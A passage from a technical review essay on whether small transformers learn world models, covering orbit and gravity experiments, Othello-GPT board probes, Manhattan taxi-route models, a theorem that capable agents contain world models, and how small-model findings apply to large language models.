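The general definition also allows a function that converts one prediction into the other before the comparison. The researchers calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state. They used 100 datasets of 100 examples, with outputs that were linear functions of the state. If the transformer extrapolated from the state, its values would match the oracle's for both similar and dissimilar pairs of orbits, but they did not. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions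 for orbits in nearly the same state.

### A line of positions and a board game

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to models trained on moves along a line and to others trained on the board game Othello. Nearly all the models' top predictions were legal moves, but their probe scores were much lower. The table includes LSTM and Mamba networks for comparison.

| Pretrained model | Line of five: R-IB | Line of five: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
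|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Models did well on lines with few positions and worse as the researchers added more. In Othello, part of the explanation is that different boards can allow the same moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones, so it tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike. Pretraining rewards only correct next-move predictions, and the same prediction is often correct for two boards with the same legal moves.

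The paper's published scores contradict its further claim that models with better probe scores adapt better to new tasks, such as deciding which player has more pieces on the board. The paper gives the size of each correlation but not its sign. The correlations with accuracy calculated from the published scores are negative, from about −0.5 to −0.96, so models with better combined scores tended to do worse. Pretraining also raised the transformer's accuracy at deciding who has more pieces from 75% to 96%, even though the pretrained model had a lower D-IB than an untrained one (0.62 compared with 0.84). Pretraining had evidently taught the model something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

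### Language models and forces

Large language models have read about Newton's law, so they might recognise it in data. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining values without saying that the numbers were forces. The masses are constant within one solar system, so a model that guesses the inverse-square law needs to find only one constant. In the paper's sample prompt, a planet at (−26.06, −7.01) has the value 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this by the squared distance, 728, gives 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 657, so the answer should be 0.0212 divided by 657, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

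Most of the predictions for five solar systems were poor. The test was small, and each answer required hundreds of calculations, so some errors may have come from arithmetic rather than the choice of gravitational law. Newer models have since replaced the three models tested.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark for language models, lets a model run experiments in simulated worlds with altered laws. In one two-dimensional world, gravity weakened with distance as 1/r instead of 1/r². The model found this law and estimated its constant from the motion of test bodies. But it wrongly concluded that all 26 bodies attracted one another, when only the central one exerted a force, and its explanation scored four out of ten. Because the model could choose its own experiments, the result is weak evidence of what it would infer from a fixed list of positions.

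### How tokens and noise affect the result

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had designed it. The first problem they identified was the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so at the start of training, the lists for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

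Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the token representations in the original model, and the probes recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. Positions on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. Force depends on distance, so a network that represented positions this imprecisely would have trouble computing the force, unless it also stored the positions in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

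To study how the map forms, they trained small networks on waves in one dimension. With D training tokens and V bins, the map's error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes the positions less precise. Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this trade-off.

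Vafa and colleagues found that tokens worked better than ordinary numbers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors, which grow when a network generates an orbit from its own predictions. In their experiments, predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Tokens limit this problem because every output has to be one of a fixed set of positions.

The solution was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training but still require the network to predict the correct next position. This taught the network to recover from its own errors. A moderate amount of noise worked best. With the best settings for each method, networks that used ordinary numbers then made smaller errors than networks that used tokens at every amount of data tested.

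### Why two positions are enough

These changes improved the predictions, but the network still did not represent force accurately. When the network was given the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 and the measurements of the ellipse, such as its length and width, with an R² of about 0.998. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Between these two lengths, the R² for the ellipse rose steadily as the context grew, while the R² for force fell.

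Two positions are enough because Newton's law is a second-order law: force determines acceleration, which is the change in velocity. The latest position determines the force, and the difference between the last two positions gives the velocity. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next ≈ now + (now − before) − Δt² × GM × now / |now|³

where M is the mass of the star, which stands at the origin. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term is the pull of gravity.

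Suppose that GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, as in the researchers' data. A planet following a circle of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step ago and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would next move to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.04 along the first axis, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

This calculation requires the mass of the star. Liu and colleagues set GM to 1 for every orbit, so their network could store that value in its weights. The stars in Vafa and colleagues' data had between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of the sun. Two positions would not have been enough for those orbits, because the same position and velocity can lead to different orbits around different stars. A third position would reveal the acceleration and therefore the mass.

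### Why the longer context predicts better

Although the two-position network represented force almost perfectly, networks with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. Suppose that every coordinate has a random error of typical size 0.1. Continuing the last two positions in a straight line gives

2 × now − before

which has a typical error of √(2² + 1²) × 0.1, or about 0.22. The error then carries over into the next step.

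With 100 positions, many of these errors cancel out. Four numbers determine a planet's orbit around a known star and its place on that orbit, and 100 positions provide 200 coordinates from which to estimate them. An ideal fit would have a typical error of about √(4/200) × 0.1 = 0.014 over the observed stretch. The advantage comes from using more observations, not from using ellipses, since an astronomer could also fit 100 observations with Newton's law.

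Training on the same orbits can therefore produce two accurate internal models, one based on the shape of the path and one on what causes it. In a blog post about the research, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu compares the first to the way people catch a ball, since they can predict its path without solving Newton's equations.

Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and so did not test directly whether their networks would adapt correctly to a new task, which was the original question. A probe can find information that a network does not use, and the taxi model mentioned earlier contained an accurate map but still proposed wrong routes. The high score for force is also less surprising than it looks. Rearranging the formula above gives the pull of gravity as

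now + (now − before) − next

The force is a simple sum of positions, so if a layer of an accurate two-position network holds both input positions and the predicted one, a linear probe can recover the force from them. The network still had to learn how gravity changes with distance, since nothing in its design specified that.

### Tests on unfamiliar cases

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would also predict correctly in situations unlike any in its training data, while one that continues ellipses would not. This is plausible for a spacecraft that passes a star and never returns, because its path is not an ellipse. It is less plausible for a heavier star. If GM were 2, the pull on the planet in the example would be 0.08, but a two-position network with GM = 1 in its weights would compute 0.04. A network with a longer context could in principle infer the stronger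 pull from the planet's earlier motion.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, report a result of this kind for pendulums. They compared two networks that each started from two images. One predicts image features, and the other learns equations of motion and applies them step by step. On familiar pendulums, the equations reduced the typical error in the angle from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. When gravity was 1.5 times as strong, the errors were 0.87 and 0.91, so the advantage disappeared. The images did not show the new strength of gravity, and the learned equations still used the old value. For a pendulum with friction, the equations kept most of their advantage.

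The same researchers also trained transformers on orbits using tokens, as Vafa and colleagues had. One version predicted each planet's movement relative to its star. A second added a component that proposed the next movement from the last two positions of all bodies, though the network could still use the full history. Instead of this component, a third had an extra training signal based on how each body moves from one step to the next. The table gives the mean squared errors in position, in squared astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun).

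| Test orbits | Relative positions | With two-position component | With extra training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Very elongated | 1.63 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| 400 steps instead of 64 | 16.6 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Higher masses | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Four planets | 104 | 50,222 | 104 |

Both additions helped with longer predictions and with elongated orbits, which appeared only rarely in training. With four planets, all three versions did worse than assuming that the planets stay still, which gives an error of 97. The version with the two-position component did by far the worst. That component adds up an effect from every other body, and in training the only other body was the star. The planets in the test did not attract one another, so any effect it added between them was wrong. The network had not learned which bodies exert a force, despite its focus on recent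 positions.

Accurate orbit prediction also did not guarantee accurate force prediction. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 25 forces per orbit and measured how well the predicted directions matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The version with the two-position component scored 0.25, compared with 0.34 for a plain model. The version with the extra training signal scored 0.54. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, that version scored 0.41 and the plain model scored 0.27. These figures come from one training run per model. In a separate experiment, training the plain model to output forces alongside positions did not improve its orbits.

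The strongest evidence that step-by-step prediction can extrapolate comes from simpler systems. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) trained tiny transformers on the logistic map:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

For r = 2.5, a sequence that starts at 0.2 continues 0.4, 0.6 and then stays at 0.6. For r = 3.2, it ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, and for larger r it can become chaotic. The training data covered only r between 2 and 3, where sequences settle on one value. Given r and the current x, the trained network reproduced the unseen patterns up to r = 4. As r increased, its sequences correctly repeated every 2, then 4, then 8 and up to 128 steps, although these changes came slightly early, the first at r = 2.97 instead of 3.

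The set-up made this easier in two ways. The network received r as an input, so it did not have to infer it. The starting values also covered nearly the whole range of x, so the training data contained the full curve x(1 − x) and only the value of its multiplier, r, was new. A plain network without attention also extrapolated, so the result probably depends more on the form of the problem than on the transformer.

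In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026) found that transformers that saw up to 512 past states never predicted a collapse in any of the four systems tested. In one simulated system, predators, their prey and the prey's food source fluctuate until a parameter passes about 0.9998, after which the predators eventually die out. The researchers trained the transformers on parameter values of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 and tested them at 1, where the transformers predicted continuing fluctuations. Reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks in which only the output weights are trained, did predict collapse.

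The difference may not show that shorter contexts are better, because the transformers of Zhai and colleagues also trained on only three parameter values, compared with a continuous range for the logistic map. As with the regression tasks described earlier, this lack of variety could explain the failure. A longer context can also help when the system is unfamiliar. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on one system could forecast others from the history in the prompt.

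Learning the right law is also not enough if the network's input does not determine the system's state. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) studied a video model of a swinging object. The model followed a subtle law of the object's motion in cases absent from training, but could not continue the swing from a single frame, which does not show how fast or in which direction the object is moving.

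None of these experiments compares the two-position and 100-position networks on the same unfamiliar orbits, so the speculation remains untested in the case that prompted it. The related results suggest that the answer depends on what changes between training and testing. A local rule can extrapolate very well if the network receives everything the rule depends on. But if the star's mass is unknown, a network that discards the earlier positions loses the evidence it needs to infer the mass.

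### Whether a short context gives away the answer

The abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* states that the added assumptions "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". This claim is fair as a comparison with earlier work. Vafa and colleagues cite a network that recovered the law of gravity after its designers built in Newton's laws of motion. Liu and colleagues supplied neither those laws nor the inverse-square formula.

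But restricting the context to two positions gives the network part of the answer. It builds in the assumption that the next position depends only on the current position and velocity, which is a central part of Newtonian mechanics. It also prevents the network from fitting an ellipse to a long series of observations. Smooth coordinates and resistance to noise are much more general assumptions, and with those alone the network represented the ellipse better than the force.

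Researchers who did not already know the law would also have had little reason to limit the context to two positions. If they had selected the network with the most accurate predictions, they would have chosen one with a longer context, which relies on the ellipse rather than the force. Liu and colleagues recognised the force-based network because they knew which quantity to probe for.

In the blog post, Liu proposes less restrictive ways to favour Newton's solution. One is to bias some attention heads towards recent positions while others keep access to the full history. Another is to train on more varied motion. Continuing an ellipse works for a single planet but fails for chaotic systems. Newton's laws apply to both, so a network trained on both would be more likely to learn them.

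## When a model has a correct internal map but still makes wrong moves

The orbit experiments left some doubt about what the networks had learned, partly because nobody knew in advance what form a law of motion would take inside a network. A board game is easier to check, since its state is the contents of each square. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The current colours of the discs determine which moves are legal, but a list of past moves does not include them.

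### Finding and editing a board inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 squares open to play was one token, and the network received no information about the rules or the layout of the board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They also trained a network on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. This network's error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

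They then fitted probes to the activations to see whether the network encoded each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes that were small nonlinear networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The same kind of nonlinear probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, which suggests that the probes weren't just working out the board from the moves.

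To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, such as from white to black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Such boards could not have appeared in training, so this is good evidence that the network computes legal moves from the board.

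*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. To recover the disc's colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right 99.6% of the time. Adding a single vector to the activations in each layer was enough to change a square on the network's internal board.

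Nanda and colleagues also found that the network has ways to find legal moves other than using its internal board. From about halfway through a game, it often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where it got the full board right. Editing the internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it probably uses the board as well.

Some of the board is easy to predict without tracking flips, because many discs keep their original colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with such predictions and concluded that the evidence for a world model is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models learned the layout of the board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT has a representation of the board and uses it for prediction,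 but argues that calling this a world model adds no evidence of wider understanding.

### Street maps from taxi rides

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied stricter tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. They represented it as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets and generated routes in three ways: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of directions such as N, NE or W. They trained a separate transformer on each kind of route.

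More than 99% of the directions the models rated most likely were legal. The model trained on shortest paths also found the shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. The researchers then tested whether the models treated equivalent situations alike. If two routes reach the same intersection and the destination is the same, the taxi has the same choices, so a model should accept the same continuations after both. The compression score measures how often it does, and a perfect score is 1.

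In another test, the researchers forced detours by replacing some of a model's moves with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Current intersection found by a linear probe | Compression score | Valid routes with no detours | Valid routes with 10% of moves replaced | Valid routes with 75% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
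| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk model handled detours best, probably because its training routes passed through many unusual places. When detours replaced its chosen move 75% of the time with the legal move it rated least likely, its share of valid routes fell to 51%.

Vafa and colleagues also rebuilt a street map from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk model. Their procedure added a false street only when it could not fit a route to the real map. The rebuilt map still contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map rebuilt from these was much closer to the real one. They took this as evidence that the model was not just making a few mistakes in writing down routes from a correct map.

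### The map in the activations

Beckmann and colleagues examined the same random-walk model in September 2026. They averaged its activations over many visits to each intersection v and subtracted the average over all intersections:

u_v = c_v − c̄

The resulting vector u_v is the direction for that intersection. To read the taxi's position during a new ride, they found the direction that best matched the current activations. For 99.6% of intersections, this gave the right answer at least 90% of the time.

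They then edited the encoded position, much as Li and colleagues had edited the Othello board. Suppose a taxi is at intersection X, and its destination is one move to the north. From another intersection, T, the same destination is one move to the east. The edit replaces X with T in the activations h:

h ← h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

If the model uses the encoded position, it should now choose east, even though the taxi is still at X. In 200 such cases, it chose the correct move for T 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% after edits with random intersections. Across a larger set, the edit worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections the researchers could test.

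The model also encodes streets. Linear probes predicted which intersection each legal move would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy for starting points left out of the probes' training. The model relies on its record of recent positions to track the taxi. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the earlier positions on rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of position readings fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

To choose among legal streets, the model uses more than its map. It also has what the researchers call a goal compass, a two-dimensional plane in its activations where the angle gives the direction from the taxi to its destination. The angle was typically off by 18°. Setting it to a chosen direction made the taxi travel roughly that way. Removing the compass reduced the share of destinations reached from 94% to 23% for those 18 to 32 moves away, but more than 99% of the model's moves were still legal.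 Choosing legal streets and heading for the destination therefore depend on different parts of the model.

### Overlapping intersections

The model's activations have 1,600 dimensions, but 90% of the variation among 4,516 intersection directions lies in 244 of them. A space of 244 dimensions has room for only 244 perpendicular directions, so the intersections' directions have to overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. On average, each intersection's direction is 48.1° from the most similar other direction.

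When the directions for two intersections overlap, a signal for one also raises the reading for the other. The cosine of 48.1° is about 0.67, so a position signal of strength 500 for the true intersection also produces a reading of about 334 for the most similar one, leaving the true intersection ahead by 166. If the signal weakens to 240, the other reading is 160 and the lead falls to 80. Noise that adds 100 to the wrong reading would leave the true intersection ahead in the first case but not in the second.

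Intersections with the same legal moves tend to be represented by similar directions, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. This makes confusing them less harmful. If the model confuses two intersections that both allow only north and south, its next move is still legal. The record of recent positions can then correct the mistake.

The Othello models that Vafa and colleagues tested in 2025 also grouped boards with the same legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this grouping to the training signal. In a smaller taxi model, grouping by legal moves appeared early in training, before the model could reliably tell individual intersections apart, and largely remained once it could. A model can therefore group states this way and still have an accurate map.

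### How a wrong intersection takes over

The routes used to rebuild the map typically connected points 32 moves apart, compared with nine in training. The model had learned from random walks, so its routes also wandered, and some were still far from their destinations after 60 moves. Beckmann and colleagues call this the stress test. The model reached the destination for 81% of origin-destination pairs and made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides.

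Most of the failures happened late in a ride and far from the destination. States with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 still to go accounted for 57% of illegal moves, though they made up only 0.1% of states on ordinary rides and 5.4% of states in the stress test. The position signal usually weakens with distance from the destination and strengthens as a ride goes on. In these states, it dropped sharply, while noise kept growing with the number of moves.

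In 25% of illegal moves, a wrong intersection with a direction fairly similar to the true one's had the strongest signal. In 29%, the signal was so weak that the leading intersection had almost nothing in common with the true one. In another 24%, the true intersection had the strongest signal, but weaker signals from wrong intersections made an illegal move more likely. A further 16% came late in rides when a separate signal to stop was active and noise was high.

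Editing the activations provided evidence that noise and a weak signal cause these failures. Removing the noise just before an illegal move cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure. Weakening the signal and adding noise on healthy rides produced illegal moves.

The detour test led to the same problem. At each move, the researchers had a 75% chance of replacing the model's choice with the legal move it rated least likely. Over 10,000 rides, the model made an illegal move in 25.6%, stopped at the destination in 63.6% and stopped somewhere else in 10.7%. A single forced move did no unusual damage to the position signal. But the least likely moves usually lead away from the destination, so repeated detours left the taxi far from it late in the ride.

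The model's activations gave the correct shared intersection after both starting routes in all 146 pairs examined, including the 94 that failed the compression test, so poor compression scores did not mean that the model confused the two routes. The disagreements came in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination from at most four moves away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

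Finally, they added the direction of the true intersection to the activations after every move:

| Test | Original model | With the position signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

This edit prevented about two thirds of the illegal rides in the stress test, so a poor position signal explains most of them. It prevented only about a quarter of the detour failures, which suggests that they also have other causes or the edit was too crude to restore the signal fully. The researchers worked out the true position from the taxi's actual moves, so the edit tests the explanation but is not a repair the model could make on its own.

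### Why outputs could not settle the question

A model's outputs alone don't show whether a wrong move comes from an error in its map or an error in where it places the taxi. Suppose a taxi is at intersection A, which has no street to the north-east, but the model's strongest position signal is for intersection B, which has one. The model chooses north-east, so anyone who rebuilds the map from its outputs has to draw a street that does not exist. A model with an accurate position signal but a false street at A on its map would make the same move.

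The comparison with random errors did not rule out the second explanation, because it spread errors evenly over routes, whereas the model's errors are concentrated in long, difficult rides. A wrong position can also spoil several moves in a row. These patterns may be why the rebuilt map looked so much worse than the one with random errors, although Beckmann and colleagues did not test this directly.

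Scores based on outputs can also be too favourable. Early in training, the smaller taxi model reached a compression score of 0.40, although fewer than 2% of its stress-test rides avoided illegal moves. A model can produce matching continuations after two routes only because it makes the same mistakes after both.

A more accurate internal map does not always lead to better moves either. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes taxi models with the same number of layers as the original model but far fewer dimensions per layer. One of these represented intersections about as accurately as the original, but under stress a wrong intersection ranked first about a third as often. It had also trained on the data six times instead of once, so its smaller size may not explain the difference.

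Much of the 2024 finding still stands. The random-walk model sometimes makes illegal moves, so it doesn't meet Vafa and colleagues' strict definition of recovery. The two models trained on shortest paths seem to lack a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% and 17.1% of their intersections. Linear probes had found the current intersection in these models more than 90% of the time. But in the one model where the researchers compared methods, edits based on a probe changed the next move as intended only about a fifth of the time. That model may therefore contain information about its position that has little effect on its moves.

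Whether a model has a bad map or a bad position signal makes little difference to someone who needs a reliable route. The distinction matters more for fixing the problem, since a model with a good map may only need more training on long and unusual rides. Testing it on ordinary rides would not reveal the weakness, because the conditions that cause it hardly ever occur on those rides.

The new method also requires labels, which limits its use in science. Beckmann and colleagues needed to know the taxi's true intersection to calculate each direction. No such labels would exist for the unmapped structures that Vafa and colleagues hoped researchers could one day discover with such models.

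### Why a capable agent must have a world model

The taxi results show that a model can fail even when it has a map. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment. This model consists of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

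The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change. Every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the full state, and its choices contain no randomness.
- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach the kitchen, then the charger", or a choice between sequences.

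The estimate P̂ comes entirely from the agent's choices, and its error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a robot succeeds in climbing a step 70% of the time. Its goal is to make ten attempts and succeed either at most r times or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these options. For r = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so a perfect robot chooses "more than six". For r = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it switches. An observer who sees the switch at r = 7 can conclude that the robot's success rate is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow this range, but an imperfect robot might switch too early or too late, which would widen it.

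With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the formula limits the error to 0.07. Reducing it to 0.007 would take goals with about 10,000 steps. The result requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything about P.

Real agents are unlikely to meet the success condition for every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound gave no guarantee. The estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of the state. The proof for partly random agents requires δ below one half.

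The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. It therefore does not establish a world model in the strong sense used for the taxi map.

The converse of the theorem is false, because an agent can have an accurate world model and still fail to achieve its goals. Richens and colleagues give planning errors as one possible cause. The taxi model shows two others, since it can lose track of its position and cannot find distant destinations without its compass. The theorem does not apply directly to the taxi model, which accepts only single destinations as goals, but the example shows why poor performance cannot prove that an agent lacks a world model.

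An agent may also be competent in only part of its environment. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) considered agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. They proved that only an optimal agent of this kind can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit under 100% for goals of every length. They therefore replaced the single guarantee for the whole environment with a separate one for each transition between states. For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, their bound on the error is about 0.03, less than half the original. Their procedure certifies a transition by checking the agent's choices against the true probability, so it works only if that probability is already known.

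## What these experiments show about general capability

Most of the experiments described so far used small transformers and artificial data. The researchers chose the hidden rule and knew which cases the training data left out, so they could tell extrapolation from recall. Deployed language models differ from these networks in their size, in how much outsiders know about their training data, in how many rules produced that data, and in how they arrive at an answer. Any of these differences could prevent a small model's successes or failures from carrying over to a deployed model.

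### Size

The regression transformer of Garg and colleagues had 9.5 million weights, while the Qwen3 model in the experiments on misleading instructions had 235 billion, about 25,000 times as many. Some failures shrink as models get larger. GPT-4, for example, stated more hidden facts than GPT-3.5 after similar fine-tuning. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), all the researchers interviewed, from both sides of the debate, accepted that failures on some reasoning tasks, especially by smaller open models, may not extend to the newest commercial ones. Other weaknesses change less with size. In the experiments with random lookup tables, the amount of data that models needed grew at about the same rate for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights.

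A network's success can also depend on its size, because one with little room to memorise may have to find a general solution. In linear regression, a smaller network needed fewer training functions before it stopped specialising. In modular arithmetic, a six-block transformer lost an ability that a four-block one kept. A larger network trained on the same data could therefore do worse on new tasks.

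Companies often train small models to decide which data to use for a large one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* reports that when researchers use the same training settings for every dataset to make the comparison fair, minor changes to those settings can reverse the conclusion about which data are better. A ranking of datasets from small models trained with one set of settings is therefore weak evidence about which data will help a large model generalise.

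### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

Outsiders can rarely be certain that a test case was absent from a commercial model's training data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that such a model may handle an apparently new combination of operations either by composing them or because it was trained on that combination. The paper also argues that, even in research with known data, many positive results for one class of models may come from how the benchmarks were built. Rezaee describes a similar problem with predictions from a few rows of a table, where some strong results cannot be distinguished from memorisation of the benchmarks.

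Some failures of small models are also irrelevant to larger models with wider training data. A transformer trained on angles from 0° to 90° may fail at 200°, but this is weak evidence about a model trained on the whole circle. Developers can often add the missing cases, and the larger model would then be useful at 200° without having extrapolated.

### One rule or many

Unlike a dataset of sums, which has one generating function, ordinary text reflects many at once, including grammar, arithmetic, geography and the habits of its writers. A model has to work out which of them applies, so even if it has learned a rule perfectly from data generated by that rule alone, it might still apply the wrong rule to mixed data. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reports errors of this kind on questions that are easy for people. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a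 changed detail and either solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise.

Models can also learn things from a mixture of rules that they would not learn from a single one. Adding one type of sum to the training data made a transformer much better at other sums, and training a model to combine string functions helped it solve number puzzles. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) applies this point to sentence structure. Several researchers had concluded that transformers are inherently poor at combining familiar structures in new ways, mostly from results on one benchmark, COGS, and its variants, in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. The paper argues against blaming the architecture until other kinds of task give the same result or someone finds the deficiency inside the network.

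### One pass or a whole system

Many small experiments test a single pass through a transformer's layers, while deployed models can write out many intermediate steps, abandon an approach, run programs and check results. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports that transformers generalised on compositional data when their training included written steps, although earlier research had found that transformers struggle with such data. The test cases were new but came from the same task as the training cases.

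When a system that includes a language model succeeds, the model may not have done the relevant computation. Rezaee separates what a model computes in its own forward pass from what a program or another tool computes for it. If a model uses Python to add two long numbers, Python supplies the general addition procedure. One study in Rezaee's review removed the language model from three widely cited systems for forecasting time series. The much smaller systems that remained did as well as the originals or better, so the language model could not explain the originals' success.

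Where the computation happens matters mainly for predicting failures, such as the errors Gemini 2.5 Pro made in copying results from Python.

### The reception of a study on number sequences

In November 2023, news outlets covered Yadlowsky and colleagues' experiment on lines and waves. Business Insider reported that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people, seemed to have "suffered a major blow". This Week Health reproduced another Business Insider headline, *Google researchers may have just turned the race to AGI upside down* (2023). Basic Thinking titled its article *Artificial intelligence is not intelligent at all say researchers*.

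Computer scientists' reactions varied. Pedro Domingos told Business Insider that people should not "get too crazy about imminent AGI". Arvind Narayanan noted that the paper "isn't even about LLMs" but welcomed its effect on opinion. Jim Fan of Nvidia was not surprised by it, because training data have to cover the cases on which a model will be tested. He argued that language models work well because their data cover almost everything people ask of them.

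All four differences apply to this study. The transformers took only numbers as input, were trained on at most a few classes of function, and answered in a single pass. Business Insider described the model as "GPT-2 scale", but even the smallest GPT-2 had more than ten times as many weights. The researchers also knew that the training data contained no sums of lines and waves. Zhang and colleagues later removed most of a similar failure by adding one type of sum to the training data.

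*Can Transformer Models Generalize via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?* (2023), a workshop version, only gives data coverage more weight than inductive bias, which is compatible with some extrapolation. Fan's rule is also too strict if taken literally, because transformers trained on a wide cap of a sphere solved tasks 60° from any in their training data. The study's successes should be interpreted with the same caution, since near-optimal choices between two classes of linear function are not evidence that a chatbot is a good statistician.

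### The "mirage" study of written reasoning

Two years later, a similar dispute arose over chain of thought. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small transformers from scratch on two operations for four-letter strings. One, here called R, moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet. The other, S, moves the last letter to the front. Each problem chained two operations, and the model had to write the intermediate string and then the answer:

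R then S: ABCD → NOPQ → QNOP

The main model had four layers of 32 dimensions. Apart from its token table, it had about 50,000 weights, nearly 200 times fewer than the regression transformers. These were some of the results:

| Chains in training | Chain in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
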